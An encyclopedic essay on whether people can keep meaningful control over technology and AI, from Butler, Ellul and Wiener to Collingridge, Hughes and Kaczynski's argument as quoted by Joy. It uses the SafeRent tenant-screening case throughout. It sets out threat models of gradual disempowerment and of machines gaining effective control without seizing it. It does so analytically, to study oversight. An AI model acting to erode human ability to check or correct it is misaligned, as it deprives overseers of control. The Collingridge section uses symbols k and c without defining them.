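# Whether humans can keep meaningful control over advanced technologies in the long run

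## What it means to control a technology

Human control over technology is the ability of people to direct the machines and systems they depend on, to check what those systems do and to correct them when they go wrong. The English writer Samuel Butler asked in 1863 whether people could keep that ability as the machinery of the steam age grew more powerful, and people now ask the same question mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). One worry is that a machine could suddenly escape its makers. Another is that people may gradually get used to conditions their grandparents would have refused, and then see nothing to object to. Both worries depend on what "control" means, and writers have used the word for quite different things.

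### A refusal that nobody could change

Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman with a housing voucher (a public subsidy towards the rent), applied for a flat and waited more than two months for an answer. Shelterforce (2025) reported that the managers kept asking her for documents, but never for proof that she could pay. She then learned by email that her credit score was too low. Louis appealed with references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. According to Fortune (2024), the management company replied that it took no appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening".

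The outcome was a score from SafeRent Solutions, which sells tenant screening to landlords. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented Louis, she and her fellow plaintiffs later alleged that landlords cannot adjust the scores. They also alleged that the scores draw on credit history, including debts unrelated to renting, and that Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers get low scores disproportionately often.

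The company's staff received the score and sent the letter, but by the company's own account they had no way to make the system produce a different score. This was oversight only on paper, because oversight means monitoring by people who are able to intervene.

### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes writing about loss of control for seldom saying what would be lost. It defines people as being in control if they can set goals that are plausibly within reach but would not come about anyway, and can then achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which a ticket holder may win but not reliably.

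They also write this as a function, f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is the system someone uses to reach it. The value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. A person or group can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. Control here is something people have over their own affairs, whereas much of the literature treats it as something they have over a machine. The machine matters here to the extent that it helps or hinders them.

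Four requirements follow, and the company that managed the flats can illustrate them all. Suppose its goal is to fill the building with paying tenants.

Someone in control of a technology must be able to change its goals as well as set them. If the owners decide to take in more families with vouchers but cannot adjust the scores, the building will keep filling up as before. Chin and colleagues expect this problem with AI in particular. An organisation that has paid a great deal for a system built around one goal will hesitate to adopt another, and if everything runs automatically, it may have no practical way to switch.

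Reaching a goal then requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, where sensing includes finding out what the last intervention did. A company screening tenants gathers facts about an applicant, decides whether to accept them, lets or refuses the flat, and checks the result. If it accepts someone who doesn't pay, the mistake appears in its accounts, but if it refuses someone who would have paid, the mistake isn't recorded anywhere, so the company could turn away good tenants for years without seeing a problem in its records.

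A loop is of little use unless its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it will meet, a requirement the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety in 1956. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and so does a powerful heater that somebody has set never to run at full strength. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety (what a system can do) from effective variety (what it will do), and only effective variety counts towards control. The managers of Louis's building could presumably read a reference and telephone a landlord, but their rule against overrides limited them to a yes or no determined by the score.

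Finally, the parts have to work towards the goal of the whole. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if it jeopardises the other, and irrelevant if it has no effect on the other. A landlord uses a credit score as a proxy for whether an applicant will pay the rent, but the score can be a poor predictor of that. An applicant's old debts, for example, are presumably less informative when public money covers part of the rent.

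The rule against overrides is more reasonable than it looks, because staff who are allowed to overrule a score might do so out of prejudice or to help a friend. Holding them to the score keeps them in line with company policy, but it also takes away their means of dealing with an unusual case. Chin and colleagues find this tension between alignment and variety in most organisations and in law.

### Whose control, and at what level

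Whether anyone lost control in this case depends on whose goals we consider. The management company may have filled its building and been content. Louis, who had already given notice on her old home, lost control over where she would live. If the plaintiffs were right, the scores were also defeating, in building after building, the goal of the legislators who passed the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, though no official had decided that they should.

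Control always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level. Whether a loss of control spreads to a higher level depends on what is there to absorb the damage. A delivery company that loses a lorry can send another. If the driver steals the load, the company has lost control of its goal, even though the driver has perfect control of his own. Chin and colleagues apply this reasoning to the *Titanic*. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments. It sank with five, but enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably still have brought the passengers to New York, though late.

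Louis lost out even though SafeRent's software neither took control of anything nor was built to seek it. Chin and colleagues give similar examples, including courts swamped by AI-generated evidence and research journals swamped by fake submissions. These institutions can no longer do their work properly, although the software has gained no authority over them.

Under a definition this broad, people lose control all the time, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. Their examples include missed trains and lost elections. We therefore need more than the term "loss of control" to distinguish a nuisance from a disaster. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that watching a system, shaping its conditions and nudging it towards an outcome already counts as control under their definition. That seems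 fair, though the reply depends heavily on the word "reliably".

Changing goals pose a harder problem. Chin and colleagues give the example of a job-seeker who, after enough rejections, gives up on finding work and decides to claim benefits or retire early. By the definition, this person is back in control, with an attainable goal and a good chance of reaching it. A whole society could stay in control the same way, by wanting less. Chin and colleagues see part of this problem, since they warn that goals can drift until they defeat higher ones, as when researchers come to aim for many publications instead of good research. But they also hold that control implies nothing about whether goals are good, and their warning doesn't cover people whose highest goals have shrunk too, because the drift then defeats no higher goal.

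### Meaningful human control

Being able to set and achieve goals also doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. That concern led to a separate standard, meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. In automated warfare, it was common to place an operator somewhere in the chain of decisions and call that control. Critics thought this was too loose. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* summarises their reasons: the operator knows too little, has too little time, and may be biased by how the machine presents the situation.

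*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the fullest account of such control. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrives at two conditions for meaningful human control.

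A system meets the condition called tracking if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and would have behaved differently had these been different. One program that failed this condition had learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures without a mistake, but it did so by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals even though its answers were right. Tracking does not require anyone to be operating the system. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that it depends on how closely the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons.

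The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It fails when different people have each kind of understanding. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The rejection of Louis's rental application looks similar. Somebody at SafeRent presumably knew how the score worked, but the people letting the flats, if the complaint was right, never learned how SafeRent had arrived at a given score.

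Picking a person to blame cannot repair this either. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. He argues that naming the safety driver as the responsible party would not satisfy tracing unless the driver had been trained for that role and the car made it feasible to perform.

The usual criticism is that the phrase doesn't specify which humans should have control, or over what. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that their definition requires human reasons but does not specify whose. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can therefore satisfy both conditions. In the case of the flat, the candidates include the owners, SafeRent's engineers, the legislators and Louis herself, and a score that tracked the owners' reasons perfectly might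 ignore hers. The object of control could be the data behind the score, the single refusal, or the choice to use scores at all. Kozlovski adds that even when everybody agrees on whose reasons matter, those reasons may not favour any one course of action. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no universally accepted definition and no place in international humanitarian law. It is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a system than as a pass-or-fail test.

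### The acceptance argument

A society can meet either standard today and slide away from it over fifty years. The acceptance argument is about that slide. It holds that people come to treat worsened conditions as normal, and so fail to notice, contest or correct them. Step by step:

1. People judge whether present conditions are good or bad against a reference point, a past state that they take as normal.
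2. Each person and each generation takes that reference point mainly from what it has itself known, so the reference point moves (ecologists speak of a shifting baseline).
3. A technology, or growing dependence on it, can make conditions worse in steps too small to stand out against so recent a reference point.
4. People also adjust their wants to the options that happen to be available, which philosophers call adaptive preference, so that even a visible loss may not trouble them.
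5. People seldom contest what they neither see nor mind, and institutions seldom correct what nobody contests.
6. A society can therefore arrive, by steps that each seemed acceptable, at conditions that an earlier generation would have rejected outright, with few people left who want to reverse them.

The argument concludes only that this can happen, and showing that it will would require evidence about how fast reference points move and how small the steps are. Premise 2 is open to doubt because it describes memory, while societies also keep reference points in statistics, laws and old books. Premise 5 is doubtful too, since people sometimes object to a situation without thinking about the past, because a neighbouring country does better or because the situation violates a principle.

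Noticing, contesting and correcting are separate abilities, as Louis's case shows. She saw at once that the refusal made no sense, but according to Shelterforce, it was months before a lawyer explained to her that a screening service was behind it and that it had not been a personal decision. The company offered no contestability, meaning the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed, but a court did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* records that two Black women with vouchers brought a class action against SafeRent and the property manager in May 2022. Correction came from outside both companies, in a five-year settlement reached in 2024. Cohen Milstein reports that under the settlement, SafeRent no longer displays a score for applicants with vouchers anywhere in the country.

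The acceptance argument applies most strongly to noticing. Louis could write her appeal because she had known landlords who could vouch for her, and she expected their word to count. Applicants who had only ever dealt with scores might fare just as badly but not know what to write in an appeal.

### Worse, or only different

Premise 3 refers to conditions getting worse, so it needs a standard for what counts as worse. The judgment of people who have adapted to those conditions is not enough alone, because adapting may have changed their standards. We also can't simply use their ancestors' standards, since earlier generations rejected many things that turned out to be harmless or good.

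One workable standard, based on the definition of control, is that a change leaves people worse off in this respect if they can no longer choose or reach goals they would still hold if they learned what had once been possible. They are no worse off if they can reach the same goals by other means, or if they gave those goals up knowing the alternative and can still go back. Chin and colleagues mention a lorry driver who did not design the brakes and could not build them, but who can check them and report a fault. That driver has lost nothing important. A driver who could not check the brakes or report a fault would have lost something, even if the brakes were far better and the lorry safer.

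The weak point is the phrase "on learning what had once been possible". Nobody can run that test on a whole population, and the answers would depend on who did the teaching. The same change also affects people differently. An applicant with an excellent credit record who used to face prejudiced landlords may well be better off with the score that excluded Louis.

### What the long run adds

Most of the people who agreed to a system are still around five years later if it proves to be a mistake, but over fifty years they retire and die, and their successors inherit a system they didn't choose. Chin and colleagues observe that this happens with constitutions. The founders lay out a structure of government, and later generations find the departments already in place and can often adjust them only slightly, if at all. Eventually, nobody is left who remembers the alternative firsthand.

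People grow more dependent on machines as they delegate to them the tasks and decisions that people used to handle. Each delegation is usually sensible on its own. But a letting office that has not read a reference in twenty years no longer employs anyone who is good at it, and if every landlord in a city uses the same tenant-scoring system, an applicant with a wrong score has nowhere else to try. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for businesses' access to large language models by late 2025. When a few similar systems replace many people, whose mistakes were unrelated, the systems may make the same mistake everywhere. Some writers call the result of long chains of such delegations gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence in small steps without any seizure of power.

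All this affects reversibility, meaning whether people can still undo a decision or a dependence, and how much money, effort and time that would take. Chin and colleagues borrow a distinction from the mathematics of stability, between failures that die down and failures that grow. A skidding lorry may straighten out and arrive an hour late, or it may end up in a fatal crash. People have stopped a large-scale failure from growing at least once. They detected the thinning of the ozone layer, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer is slowly recovering. But that kind of recovery depends on abilities that a long decline may weaken. Louis could turn to a court with authority over the company that refused her. Humanity as a whole has no such authority above it, so people would have to find and undo a mistake on that scale with whatever abilities the mistake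 had left them.

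## Arguments from 1863 to 2000 that technology escapes its makers

Samuel Butler suspected in 1863 that people had already lost the ability to undo their dependence on machines. By 2000, other writers had reached similar conclusions from arguments about efficiency, speed, the growth of large organisations and the timing of knowledge about a technology's effects. Most of them described people making individually sensible choices that led to outcomes nobody had chosen, rather than machines seizing power. Historians often classify these arguments as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Several of the writers held weaker views, which have lasted better.

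### Butler and the breeding of machines

Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter under the name Cellarius, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. Watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and might one day drive clocks to extinction. The small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe was a vestigial organ, left over from a broad foot that once kept the hot bowl off the table. Underneath the joke is an argument:

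1. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines develop by human selection.
2. Machines improve far faster than people do.
3. As they improve, more people spend their lives building and tending them, and more of life depends on them.
4. People will not stop this, because they get something they want from each improvement.
5. Machines will therefore come to hold "the real supremacy over the world".

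Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, without cruelty. People would probably live better, since the machines would need them for fueling, repairs and reproduction. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, and Butler adds that any objection that this is impossible proves we are already "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

This test of reversibility is too strict. Nobody could give up farming or sewers either, and few would call that dependence bondage. To control a technology, people need to be able to change it, but they don't need to be able to live without it.

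According to the preface of *Erewhon*, Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, and it became part of that novel, published in 1872. The people of Erewhon have destroyed every machine invented in the 271 years before their revolt, a sum of years they settled on by compromise. The scholar who persuaded them had argued that custom is powerful and the change gradual, so nothing would ever rudely shock people's sense of what they are owed. That is close to the third premise of the acceptance argument, that conditions can worsen in steps too small to stand out. Butler had mixed views on this, and another Erewhonian philosopher replies that machines are only limbs kept outside the body, as a spade is an extension of the forearm.

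The analogy with breeding is the weak part of Butler's argument. Human selection made cattle and dogs tamer, and people can select obedient machines too. Butler's conclusion needs the further assumption that many people choose machines separately, each for their own benefit, and that nobody chooses the combined result. Competition between armies or firms would have that effect, but Butler doesn't discuss it in the letter. He also admits that people and machines depend on each other, which could be true whichever of them was in charge.

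### Ellul and the one best way

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul moved the argument from machines to methods. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964; first published in French in 1954) is about "technique", by which he means every rationally developed method, in any field, that is the most efficient available at the time. Production lines, filing systems, advertising campaigns and athletes' training schedules are all examples of technique.

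Ellul argues that people once had a purpose and looked for a means. As means become very powerful, people turn their attention to improving them, and the purposes fade into words such as "happiness" or "justice" that nobody examines. The only remaining choice is which method gets the most out of what goes in, and people settle that by measuring. In *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner quotes Ellul's claim that the human chooser has become "a device for recording effects and results". Ellul adds that when a method does not suit people, experts use other methods, such as vocational guidance or propaganda, to adapt the people to it. He concludes that technique sets its own course, and that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided".

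Ellul's account of how people are adjusted was new. Butler compares humans to well-fed livestock, whereas Ellul describes a man who has worked without a pause in a clean, well-designed workplace and comes home with rested muscles and worn-out nerves. He goes to the cinema and imagines himself a hero for an hour or two. Ellul thinks the man loses something by this, because people used to dream that things would change, which gave them hope for the future, but in the film what ought to change already has. If he is right, entertainment makes people less ready to contest their conditions, even when they are aware of them.

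But "the most efficient method" has no clear meaning until somebody decides what to measure. The road layout that moves the most cars per hour is not the one that kills the fewest pedestrians. The choice Ellul describes as automatic is usually one that somebody made earlier, when picking the measure. His partial answer is that technicians leave out whatever they cannot treat mathematically, so the measurable goals win. This happens often, but it is only a tendency, and people can argue about a measure once they recognize it as one.

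A more serious problem is that no evidence could refute Ellul's argument, because no conceivable event would count as people regaining control. He classes devices that engineers build to control other devices as technique of the second degree, and he dismisses philosophers' proposals for a new humanism as a pious hope.

His closing example counts against his claim that efficient methods are adopted automatically. In 1960 the weekly *l'Express* collected scientists' forecasts for the year 2000, among them wholly synthetic food, knowledge sent by coded signals straight into the nervous system, and a ban on natural reproduction in favour of artificial insemination from the "highest human types". Most of this was not yet possible, but cattle breeders were already using artificial insemination on a large scale because it was efficient. Despite that efficiency, no state imposed it on its people.

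### Wiener and the supervisor who is too slow

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought people dismissed Butler too easily. Butler's machines supplied only power, whereas the new ones also did some of the thinking. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacks the belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it, and that the maker can therefore always step in.

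His evidence was a program that played draughts. It gave numerical weights to such things as pieces captured and freedom of movement, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and went back over past games, looking for the weights that best separated wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener's argument about such machines runs as follows:

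1. A machine can act faster than its supervisors can work out what it is doing.
2. To prevent harm, supervisors need a way to intervene, and they also need to know in time that they should.
3. Some of what a machine does cannot be undone.
4. The purpose that people put into a machine may differ from what they really want.
5. A machine can therefore do irreparable harm even though its supervisors held the off switch throughout and could, given long enough, have understood every step.

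Wiener compares the supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over, just as a paralysed person would, because the body no longer signals its position to the brain. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, the sensing part of the loop has failed while the intervening part still works. Wiener's account improves on Butler's and Ellul's because it describes a mechanism that engineers can check for in a particular machine.

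Clear cases have since occurred in finance. In August 2012, for example, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it, and the firm lost more than $400 million.

Speed alone does not establish Wiener's conclusion. People already rely on fuses and automatic trading halts, which act as fast as the machines they guard but were designed without that time pressure. A supervisor need not follow every step if the machine cannot leave a range that people chose beforehand. Choosing that range is difficult because designers can only guard against harms they have thought of. Speed has little to do with one of Wiener's own examples, in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner. He learns only from the pile of unsold bottles that production should have stopped six months earlier, and a monthly stocktake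 would have saved him. The fault is the wrong purpose, which is Wiener's fourth premise. His remark about war games is more worrying for the same reason. A machine trained on a game whose scoring differs from the country's interests might achieve a winning score at the cost of the country itself, and there would never be enough real wars to learn from to correct the scoring.

Wiener also considers change that is too slow for one person to follow. He writes that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in the life of an individual. A scientist therefore sees only a small part of the process and can hardly judge whether it serves the ends he or she cares about. Fuses do not help here, because the difficulty is that people do not live long enough to watch a century of technical change, whereas with a trading program they react too slowly.

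### Winner on drift

Winner wanted to keep only what was sound in the determinist tradition. The tradition's best-known sentence is Marx's claim that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Winner reads Marx as also making a more modest point, that each generation inherits tools and working arrangements it did not choose and seldom thinks of reviewing. Real choices exist, but they arise rarely, and a few people make them for many others. When a badly built supertanker breaks up on the rocks, for example, it is odd to say that "we" chose the design of the ship, the owner's corporation or the laws of the sea.

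Winner uses the term "technological drift" for what happens when many innovations, each adopted for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no person or institution foresees or steers. His main example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s, a schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to their district for fishing trips. The herders saw that it could replace skis and dog sleds and let them do the yearly round-up in a single operation. They gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to the animals, and tame reindeer went wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly because the snowmobile chases strained pregnant females. Families who could not afford to buy and maintain the machines sold their reindeer and stopped herding. The society had been highly egalitarian, but it very quickly divided into winners and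 losers.

The Skolts knew exactly what they were buying, and no one deceived them, but they never had occasion to decide whether to exchange one way of life for another. By the standard in the previous section, the families who lost their herds were worse off, since they would have needed tame reindeer to return to the old herding. It is less clear whether the families who did well, and who got telephones and washing machines, were worse off. Pelto thought that neither technology nor culture alone explained the change, because much depended on how individual herders responded.

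Drift is also a problem for a common theory of democracy, in which groups see that their interests are threatened, organise and bargain. If people cannot see how a technology affects them until after it has done so, they organise too late and can ask only for compensation. Winner calls this politics "barndoor closure", after the proverb about shutting the barn door once the horse has bolted. By the time people notice the effects, contesting them can no longer lead to correction.

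These problems are older than modern machines. Winner quotes Solon of Athens on how nobody can tell where an action will end, though he insists that many side effects were foreseeable. Anyone could have predicted, for example, that cities would become louder. He describes such effects as "not not intended", meaning that nobody wanted them and no plan included anything to prevent them. People expect a new technology to do more than its inventors planned, welcome the extra effects, and put up with the bad ones. A group that included the economist Herbert Simon and the historian Melvin Kranzberg noticed that no institution had the job of making the strongest possible case against a technical trend. The group proposed more research and more public involvement, which Winner scornfully called a patch job. But if the effects were foreseeable, as he says, paying people to foresee them seems a reasonable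 place to start.

### Winner on reverse adaptation

Drift frustrates people's aims without changing them. Winner's other idea is reverse adaptation, which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

In everyday life, this happens when people who have to be quick and productive at work begin to apply the same standards to leisure, learning and conversation. Winner's example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which treat reading as taking in a quantity of information per minute. Measurement has a similar effect. In the 1970s, students answered American university entrance tests with pencil marks that a computer scored, and an official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop teaching writing if the College Board did not test it. The College Board did later adjust its main test to serve that aim, adding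 a compulsory essay in 2005, but it made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021.

The large-scale form is more ambitious. As an argument it goes like this:

1. A large technical system, such as an electricity network, needs steady supplies, customers, money and favourable laws. Whatever its managers do not control is a risk to it.
2. The purposes that society sets for the system are among the things they do not control.
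3. The system's size, wealth and command of information let its managers influence those purposes.
4. As large systems spread, society will therefore increasingly choose its ends to suit the systems it already has.

Winner lists five ways this happens. Firms free themselves from the market by buying up suppliers or signing long contracts. They come to dominate the agencies meant to regulate them, as American railways and oil companies did. An organisation that has finished its task looks for another. Winner's example is NASA, which after the moon landings proposed shuttles, flights to Mars and asteroid colonies to keep its teams together. Advertisers create wants that the system can satisfy. Finally, an organisation announces a threat or a shortage that only its own expansion can meet, and outsiders lack the information to question it. American power companies combined the last two in the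 1970s, spending millions to advertise power-hungry appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

Reverse adaptation resembles adaptive preference in that people end up wanting what is on offer, but in Winner's account organisations shape those wants deliberately. He rejects the Marxist habit of calling such wants false, since someone who wants an automatic garage door really does want one. His complaint is that the want is not independent of the industry that produced it, so it cannot act as a check on that industry. This matters for the acceptance argument because public satisfaction with a technology is then poor evidence that the technology serves people well.

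Two objections have some force. First, Winner writes of systems that "seek" missions and "decide" to seek political cures, and although he reminds readers that people do the acting, one may wonder what the word "system" adds. NASA's managers wanted to keep their budgets, aircraft workers wanted to keep their jobs, and political scientists have long known that interest groups lobby. Winner would reply that replacing the managers makes little difference, because any intelligent person in their position would face the same bills, contracts and breakdowns. The second objection is that he did not test this claim, which historians could do by, for instance, comparing the same industry under public and private ownership.

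The other objection is that society often rejects such projects. Winner names America's supersonic airliner among his examples of projects that firms needed more than the nation did, but Congress had cut off its funding in 1971, six years before his book appeared. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later. Winner acknowledges that his five patterns are not universal and that he is offering a hypothesis about which way of setting goals will become more common. These cases don't refute that hypothesis, but they do show that a legislature with its own source of money can resist pressure for such projects.

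Winner also disagrees with Ellul's prediction that all large systems would eventually merge under a central state. He thinks organisations strong enough to reshape society's purposes are also strong enough to resist a central planner. He instead foresees many powerful systems with nobody coordinating them, which may be harder to correct than a single one.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of why it is hard to prevent a technology's harms in time. A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet know what harms it will cause. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

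*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why a technology becomes harder to change as its effects become clearer. An early technology has no settled form, so a regulator has little to study. Its effects appear only as firms build it into products, sell these widely and fit them into social and economic life, and this same process makes the technology hard to change.

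The dilemma exists when people understand a technology's effects well enough to act only once changing course is no longer practical. If they understand the effects sooner, they have time to correct the mistake.

The dilemma arises only when people learn a technology's effects late and can no longer easily change course. If they learn late but change stays easy, they can correct the mistake, as they do with an unpopular one-way street. If change quickly becomes impossible but the effects are known from the start, they can choose well at the beginning. The Skolts faced both problems. When they bought the snowmobiles, they could not know what would happen to the herds, and by the time they knew, the tame animals were gone.

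The dilemma fails wherever something makes *k* earlier or *c* later. Medicines laws make *k* earlier by requiring trials on a few thousand patients before a company may sell to millions. This works when an effect shows up among a small number of users, but a trial of a hundred cars would not have revealed traffic jams. Available substitutes make *c* later, which partly explains why governments could still ban ozone-destroying chemicals decades after industry had adopted them.

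People sometimes have an early chance to control a technology and do not use it. In 1924, workers at American plants making the lead additive for petrol died of poisoning. The next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton publicly warned that exhaust fumes could poison the public. Oil companies went on adding lead for half a century, carmakers designed engines around the fuel, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. The warnings came early, when change was cheap, so Collingridge's dilemma does not explain the delay. Winner's account of firms that control the information about their own products explains it better.

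Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the work behind it. One effect is that people treat the dilemma as proof that control is hopeless. Collingridge instead concluded that we should prefer decisions we can correct later.

The dilemma also depends on the assumption that people will recognise a harm once it has appeared. If their goals have meanwhile adapted to the technology, *k* may never arrive, because they will know all the facts about its effects and see nothing wrong with them.

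### Hughes and momentum

Collingridge says that technologies become hard to change, and the American historian Thomas Hughes described why. In a 1969 article, he followed a group of German chemical engineers at the firm BASF, which learned before and during the First World War to make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure. After the war, the firm had expensive plant and specialists in high-pressure chemistry. They turned to making methanol, and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel. In 1933 the company, by then part of the combine IG Farben, signed a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed it a price and a market.

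Thomas Hughes argued that large technological systems gain momentum as they grow. *Networks of Power* (1983) traces this through the electrification of the United States, Germany and Britain. A large system accumulates equipment that its owners must pay off, workers whose skills are worth little elsewhere, university courses that train more of them, and officials and suppliers whose careers depend on it. All these people have reason to keep the system growing in its present direction, which makes it hard to stop or redirect. Hughes concluded that society shapes young systems more than they shape society, but that this mostly reverses as the systems mature.

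This version has an advantage over Ellul's because a historian can count its ingredients. It also explains how momentum ends. Debts get paid, machinery wears out and specialists retire, and an outside shock can speed all this up. In 1973, American carmakers had factories, dealers and customers committed to large cars that used a lot of fuel. After that year's oil embargo, Congress passed fuel-economy standards, and by the mid-1980s the average new car went roughly twice as far on a gallon. The system's considerable momentum had given way within about twelve years. But the shock did not reduce Americans' dependence on cars, which suggests that a push strong enough to change one component may leave the system as a whole untouched.

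### The reply from social shaping

In the 1980s, a group of sociologists and historians attacked determinism by studying how particular designs came about. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's best-known case, from 1984, is the bicycle. The athletic young men who rode the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s found it fast and impressively risky, though in hindsight it looks like a clumsy step towards the modern one. Women and older men saw a machine that threw its riders over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker say that these groups were in effect looking at different machines, and that no engineering fact settled whose view mattered. The air-filled tyre began as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began to win. The design settled once the tyre met the racers' needs too.

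Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected more such cases in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). In one, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains why refrigerators hum. Gas refrigerators had no motor and made no noise. Electric ones won in America largely because companies such as General Electric had the money to develop and promote them, and stood to gain if households used more electricity.

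This is a strong reply to Ellul. If the most efficient method were adopted automatically, people would not have fought over the bicycle's design, and General Electric would not have needed to advertise. The studies show that people with interests and money were involved at the points where Ellul sees only calculation.

This argument is weaker against Winner, who never said that designs are inevitable and whose work MacKenzie and Wajcman reprinted. People could have made something differently in 1925, but that does not mean that anyone can change it now, or that the people who live with it had any part in the decision. Cowan's story fits reverse adaptation rather well, since a company that sold generating equipment to the electricity utilities helped to decide what households would want. In 1993 Winner complained that the new sociologists studied the groups who shaped a technology and ignored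 those who had no voice in it. He also complained that they lost interest once the design was settled, which was when its consequences began. The method can easily be extended to the groups it ignored, but his second complaint is true of much of the work.

Social shaping helps show when people can still influence a technology. Designs are most open to change early, while groups still disagree about what the technology is for, but Collingridge says that this is also when people know least about its effects. The two schools describe different parts of the same life cycle, much as Hughes thought.

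Belief in technological determinism has effects whether or not determinism is true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes as its motto a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but it matters when influential people think it does. An official who is sure that nothing can change a technology's course will not spend money or risk their reputation trying, and the technology will then take the course the official expected.

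### Joy, Kaczynski and the off switch

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. Its argument concerns robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and a large industry, and it explodes once. Joy feared that the new technologies would need mainly knowledge and that their products might copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could cause unlimited harm. This adds to Wiener's account of irreversible harm, because a mistake that copies itself keeps growing after its makers stop.

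The passage that readers remember is one that Joy quoted. He had come across it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, was troubled by it, and found on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski. Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. One of them badly wounded the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Joy called the bomber's actions murderous, but he reluctantly saw some merit in the reasoning and felt obliged to face it. The argument was not very original. Kaczynski had studied Ellul closely, and the Wikipedia article on *The Technological Society* reports his brother's remark that the book "became Ted's Bible". The murders are no evidence for or against the reasoning, which goes as follows:

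1. Machines will come to make many decisions with better results than people do.
2. People will hand over those decisions one after another, because they want the better results.
3. The decisions needed to keep society running will become too complicated for people to make sensibly.
4. By then, people will depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide.
5. The machines will then be in effective control, although nobody handed power to them and they never tried to seize it.

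The argument combines Butler's point about human dependence on machines with Wiener's about the gap in human understanding of them, and it does not require machines to have wishes of their own. Its second premise is plausible up to a point, since people usually start delegating to machines because the results are better. But whether the results are better depends on who is judging and what they measure, as it did in Ellul's argument.

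Kaczynski's conclusion does not follow from the third premise alone. Airline passengers cannot fly the plane, but they decide where to go, and through their governments they decide how safe it has to be. People who lack the skill to make a decision can still set its goal, compare results and change the supplier. The conclusion follows only if they lose those abilities too. The passage doesn't show that they will, although they could if the machines also produced the reports by which people judged them, or if no one remained who could tell a good result from a bad one.

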